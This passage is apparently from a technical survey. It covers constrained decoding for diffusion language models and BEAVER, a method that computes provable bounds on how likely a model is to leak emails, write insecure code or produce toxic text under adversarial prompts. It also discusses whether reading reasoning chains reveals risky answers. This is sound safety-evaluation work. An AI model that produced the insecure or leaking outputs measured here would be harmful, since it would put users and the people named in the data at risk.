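Suresh and colleagues proved that DINGO's output for each block can always be extended to a valid string, provided that the model gives at least one such output a nonzero probability. They also proved that no other valid output is more probable under the model's predictions. These results are narrower than their description of the method as preserving the model's distribution. DINGO always returns the most likely valid string, whereas a method that preserved the distribution would return each valid string in proportion to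 its probability.

### Results and limits of DINGO

The team tested four diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM-Symbolic and on requests for JSON that fits a given schema, which describes the required fields. A JSON response counted as correct if it fit the schema, even if the information in it was wrong.

| Model | Mathematics, no mask | Mathematics, greedy | Mathematics, DINGO | JSON, no mask | JSON, greedy | JSON, DINGO |
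|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 25% | 30% | 31% | 57% | 80% | 100% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 19% | 27% | 32% | 87% | 78% | 100% |
| Dream-Base-7B | 17% | 21% | 23% | 15% | 23% | 100% |
| Dream-Instruct-7B | 32% | 34% | 36% | 85% | 30% | 100% |

DINGO scored only 1 to 5 points higher than greedy masking on mathematics. The difference was much larger on JSON, where greedy masking did worse than no mask with both instruct models. Suresh and colleagues explain that greedy masking often produced the beginning of a valid file but not a complete one. Their own proof also guarantees only a valid beginning, so the 100% figure for complete files is an experimental result.

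The abstract reports a gain of up to 68 percentage points over unconstrained output, but this figure matches DINGO's gain over a combined baseline that takes the better of the unconstrained and greedy results for each problem. With Dream-Base-7B, the combined baseline reached 32%, 68 points below DINGO. Unconstrained output alone was 85 points below DINGO.

DINGO is optimal only within one block. When a model writes several blocks in sequence, the best choice for the first can lead to a worse text overall, just as greedy masking can within a block. The method also handles only formats that a regular expression can describe. Regular expressions cannot match brackets nested to unlimited depth, so they can capture a fixed JSON schema but not the full syntax of most programming languages.

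### Context-free grammars for diffusion models

In August 2025, Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev extended constrained generation for diffusion models to context-free grammars, which can describe unlimited nesting (*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*). Whenever the model proposes a token, their software checks whether the remaining gaps can still be filled in a way that satisfies the grammar, and rejects the token if they can't. If the model gets stuck or runs out of space, the software can complete the text with a valid string of its own.

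At least 99% of outputs then had valid form, on tasks in C++, JSON and a notation for chemical molecules, but the share of correct answers rose by only about 2 percentage points on average. In C++, the share of LLaDA 8B's programs that were valid rose from 13.3% to 99.7%, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 3.8% to 5.3%, so most of the repaired programs were still wrong. Rejecting tokens had raised the share of valid programs only to 36.1%, and the software's own completions supplied the rest.

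Mündler and colleagues keep the check manageable by letting each gap hold any number of tokens, although the real number of blanks is fixed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lookahead-Then-Verify* that this can leave the model with no valid way to fill the blanks. In C, for example, the parentheses of a "for" loop must contain two semicolons. If the model closes the parentheses with only one blank between them, the earlier method accepts the closing parenthesis even though one blank is normally too small for both semicolons.

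Their alternative, LAVE, fills the blanks before the latest token with samples from the model's own predictions, then uses a parser to check whether any of the resulting texts could still become valid. In a trial on C++ programs with some tokens hidden, ten samples were enough to find a valid filling in 98.1% of cases for one model and 97.3% for another. LAVE can therefore occasionally reject a good token, but it accepts one only after finding a filling that works. Zhang and colleagues report that nearly 100% of outputs were syntactically valid in almost all of their tests. Like the method of Mündler and colleagues, LAVE checks proposed tokens one at a time, whereas DINGO searches for the most probable valid string.

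Enforcing a grammar doesn't prevent harmful output, since a valid JSON file can contain dangerous instructions. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the formal languages these methods use can't express constraints such as avoiding toxic language. *BEAVER* leaves the model's output unconstrained and instead bounds the probability that it breaks a rule.

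## Computed bounds on the probability of harmful output

A language model that gives a harmful response once in every 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of giving none in a sample of 1,000, but it would give about 100 in a million uses. BEAVER calculates how likely a model is to give a response that fails a chosen test, accounting for responses that never turn up in a sample. Suresh and colleagues released it in December 2025 and revised it heavily in November 2026.

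Evaluators who sample a model's responses can report a confidence interval for the probability of failure. If none of 1,000 responses fails, the standard Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.37%. Such an interval can miss the true probability by chance, and its lower end stays at zero until a response fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) find failures sooner by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, which they create by steering its internal activations. They then reweight each response by how likely the original model would be to give it. This takes fewer samples, but the result is still an estimate. BEAVER instead adds up the exact probabilities of responses to produce sound bounds, meaning bounds that always hold.

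Suresh had already worked on guarantees for ordinary neural networks. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) showed how to reuse a network's certificate after compressing the network, up to 4.1 times faster than starting again. That guarantee is statistical because it relies on random samples. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) checked properties that involve several runs of a network, such as whether one small change could fool it on many inputs. RABBit uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and computes limits for each, and BEAVER applies the same idea to a model's possible responses. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) credits RABBit as an early use of the technique for such properties, but argues that splitting on the differences between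 runs works better than splitting on single neurons.

### How BEAVER finds its bounds

BEAVER arranges the possible responses to one prompt as a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds a token. An oracle, meaning a fixed and repeatable test, sorts complete responses into passes and failures. The search has four steps:

1. Start with the empty response, which has a probability of 1 and is unresolved.
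2. Take the most probable unresolved sequence and run one forward pass on it.
3. Add the continuations to the tree with their probabilities. The oracle judges any that are complete, and the rest stay unresolved.
4. Update the bounds and return to step 2, until every unresolved sequence is less probable than a chosen tolerance or the budget of forward passes runs out.

The bounds on the probability of passing are

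lower bound = passed

upper bound = passed + unresolved = 1 − failed

where each word stands for the total probability of the responses in that group.

Suppose that responses with a total probability of 0.55 have passed, 0.15 have failed and 0.30 are unresolved. The probability of passing is 0.55 if all the unresolved responses fail and 0.85 if they all pass, so the bounds are [0.55, 0.85]. Suresh and colleagues call a prompt risky if the model's probability of passing is below 0.9. Here the probability can't exceed 0.85, so BEAVER can certify the prompt as risky before the search ends. If the search continues and resolves a response with a probability of 0.10, the bounds tighten to [0.65, 0.85] if it passes or [0.55, 0.75] if it fails.

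A prompt counts as safe once the lower bound reaches 0.9. If the search ends with 0.9 still between the bounds, the prompt remains undecided.

Some oracles can reject a response before it is complete. An insecure line of code, for example, stays in the program whatever the model writes next, so BEAVER can count the whole branch as failed without exploring it. BEAVER also drops very unlikely tokens to save time, but it keeps their probability in the upper bound, so the bounds remain sound.

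Expanding the most probable sequence first reaches the tolerance in the fewest expansions. Adding a token never makes a sequence more probable, because it multiplies the probability by at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search can't stop while any unresolved sequence has a probability of 0.001 or more, so every search order must expand all such sequences. BEAVER expands only those, because it never picks a less probable sequence while one of them remains.

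This also limits the computation. At any given length, at most 1,000 sequences can each have a probability of 0.001 or more, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For responses of up to 32 tokens, the search therefore needs at most 32,000 forward passes, far fewer than the number of possible responses.

In tests on two models, two other search orders needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many forward passes and changed the number of risky prompts by at most two. An order that happened to reach the failing responses early could still certify a particular prompt as risky sooner, because a prompt can be certified before the search reaches the tolerance.

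### Results on privacy, code and toxicity

The November 2026 experiments cover five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 adversarial prompts for each of three tasks. On the privacy task, a response fails if it contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron emails. On the code task, it fails if a detector finds a known insecure pattern in the model's C or C++ code. On the toxicity task, it fails if the classifier Detoxify scores it at least 0.5 at any point as the model writes it.

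The table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER certified as risky, out of 300. The percentages are explained below.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (at least 45%) | 103 (at least 29%) | 54 (at least 13%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 (at least 42%) | 117 (at least 33%) | 281 (at least 90%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (at least 48%) | 120 (at least 34%) | 262 (at least 83%) |
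| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 (at least 46%) | 97 (at least 27%) | 93 (at least 25%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (at least 44%) | 155 (at least 45%) | 279 (at least 89%) |

Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier, which draws responses at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Across the five models, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts as the sampling verifier did, and 1.2 times as many code prompts. With Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 281 toxicity prompts as risky and the sampling verifier certified 52. On privacy, the two methods gave almost the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed about 13 times as many forward passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

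Toxicity shows the largest difference, probably because free text can continue in many ways. Each sampled response therefore has a tiny probability and barely changes the bounds, whereas BEAVER can rule out a toxic opening together with all its continuations.

The sampling verifier is a poor substitute for ordinary sampling. Its bounds are sound, like BEAVER's, so a repeated response doesn't tighten them and an improbable one barely does. Ordinary sampling can instead give a confidence interval, which uses every sample. On the first 50 toxicity prompts, BEAVER's bounds put Gemma-3-12B's average probability of failure at 70% or more. If seven out of ten sampled responses to a prompt failed, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of failure would run from about 35% to 93%, well above the 10% threshold for calling the prompt risky. Ten responses of 32 tokens take at most 320 forward passes,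 while BEAVER used an average of 544 on those prompts. BEAVER's advantage over a confidence interval is that its verdicts have no built-in error rate, which matters more when someone needs verdicts on thousands of prompts.

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on code and toxicity and 3.5 seconds on privacy, with 32 prompts running at once. A run of 300 code prompts took about 24 minutes. Most models ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the largest needed two. On toxicity, the classifier took 73% of the time because BEAVER called it after every token.

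Proving that a prompt is safe is harder than proving that it is risky, since a proof of safety has to account for at least 90% of the probability. On code, BEAVER proved 143 of Qwen3-4B's 300 prompts neither safe nor risky. In a separate run on the same model, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of prompts proved safe from 24 to 93, but the number proved risky only from 100 to 108. Each tenfold reduction in tolerance took five to seven times as many forward passes.

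### From single prompts to a distribution

Each certificate covers only one prompt, so Suresh and colleagues drew the 300 prompts for each task at random from a larger set of between 4,096 and 10,000. They then used the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate a lower bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole set. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for every model, as are at least 27% of the code prompts and 13% of the toxicity prompts.

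These percentages combine an exact verdict on each prompt with a statistical claim about the set. They are minimums, because some of the unresolved prompts may also be risky. The team generated the set from adversarial templates, so the percentages do not show how often the models would fail with ordinary users.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning before its answer, so a developer might hope to spot a harmful answer by reading the chain. Suresh and colleagues tested whether this works on two models. They sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task, then bounded the probability that the answer after each chain would pass.

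For code, the team examined chains of thought that contained a draft with no insecure pattern. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 11 of 49 such chains (22%) led to answers that BEAVER certified as risky. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 80 of 164 did (49%). In the cases the team inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer. The chain therefore did not show the risk, but this is not evidence that the models planned one thing and did another.

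In the toxicity task, chains that ended in a decision to refuse led to risky answers in only 5.8% of cases for the DeepSeek model and 3.0% for the Qwen model. BEAVER could still seldom certify the answers as safe, because a model can word a refusal in many ways and the probability of each wording may fall below the tolerance. Each task had only ten prompts, so all these percentages could change considerably with a different set.

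### Changes from the first version

In the December 2025 version, Suresh and colleagues tested four models on 100 mathematics problems, 100 prompts about Enron email addresses and 204 pieces of unfinished Rust code. They reported bounds 6 to 8 times tighter than those from sampling, and 3 to 4 times as many high-risk cases. Their ICLR 2026 abstract still gives these figures.

The revision drops mathematics, adds toxicity, switches from Rust to C and C++, and extends the guarantee from single prompts to distributions. It also allows oracles that can judge only complete responses, whereas the first version required that a response that had broken a rule would still break it however the response continued. The first version expanded the most probable sequence as a rule of thumb, and the revision adds a proof that this is the order that requires the least computation. Wadhwa is now first author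 and Suresh second, the reverse of the original order.

The claim about privacy changed the most. In the first version, BEAVER found 67 high-risk prompts for Qwen3-4B and sampling found 15. In the revision, both methods found 153. The prompts were different, but the main reason for the change is probably the larger budget. The first version allowed 100 forward passes per prompt, enough for only about six sampled responses of the full 16 tokens, while the sampling verifier in the revision used about 250. BEAVER's advantage on privacy is therefore better understood as speed.

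### A search aimed at rare harms

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree, but specifically for harmful responses. They compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless examples to find a direction associated with harm, then favor branches whose activations lie in that direction. The sum of the exact probabilities of the harmful responses they find is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm. If the activations predict harm poorly, the bound is lower but still valid.

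In their tests, ordinary sampling with a budget of about 1,000 tokens never found a harmful response, while the guided search usually did. The resulting lower bounds ranged from about 10^-34 to just over one in a million. These bounds prove that harmful responses are possible but give little idea of how common such responses are, since the confidence intervals from the same tests had upper ends between 4% and 28%.

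Suresh and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this method and ran it on 50 code prompts and 50 toxicity prompts with two models. With the same number of forward passes per prompt as BEAVER, it certified 51 of the 200 cases as risky, while BEAVER certified 92. The method can't certify any prompt as safe, because it gives no upper bound on the probability of harm. But the 10% threshold favors BEAVER, because the other method is meant for finding much rarer failures.

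### How far the guarantee extends

BEAVER counts rare failures when it finds them, but it can't yet rule them out. At the lowest tolerance tested, its upper and lower bounds for Qwen3-4B on code prompts were still about 15 percentage points apart on average. To prove that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, BEAVER would have to narrow that gap to less than 0.01 percentage points.

The certificates also cover only short responses, up to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. That is enough for an email address or a line or two of code, but not for detailed instructions. Longer responses spread the probability over more sequences, which makes the bounds harder to tighten.

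The main results apply at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. Many developers use lower temperatures and exclude unlikely tokens, which concentrates the probability on fewer responses. With one such combination, the number of open code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, with nearly all of the newly resolved prompts classified as safe, and the search took about a quarter as many forward passes. Someone who knows a deployed model's settings can therefore get more informative bounds with less computation.

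BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, which are available for open-weight models, but companies that run models on their own servers often don't share them with outsiders. These probabilities can vary slightly between runs, and repeating the whole procedure changed between 3 and 6 of 300 verdicts. A certificate also applies to only one set of weights, so fine-tuning of the kind TAR was designed to resist would require running BEAVER again.

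BEAVER's most serious limitation is its oracle, the test used to judge outputs. A bound on the probability of failing that test is only as informative about harm as the test itself. The privacy oracle, for instance, does not distinguish an address that a model memorized from one it guessed from a person's name. Good test results do not establish that a classifier is reliable either, since *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) found provable regions of failure even in harm classifiers that had performed well in practical tests.

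Suresh and colleagues reply that benchmarks rely on the same oracles, and that a looser detector defines a weaker property without making the certificate unsound. This is a fair defense of BEAVER against benchmarks, because replacing sampling with exact bounds does not make the oracle less accurate, but it is a less convincing defense of the word "risky". If the oracle misjudges responses with a total probability of e, the true probability of an acceptable response can lie as much as e outside the bounds. In the earlier example, an error of 0.06 would raise the upper limit from 0.85 to 0.91, and the prompt might not be risky. Estimating e requires people to check a sample of the oracle's decisions, so any claim about actual harm is partly statistical.
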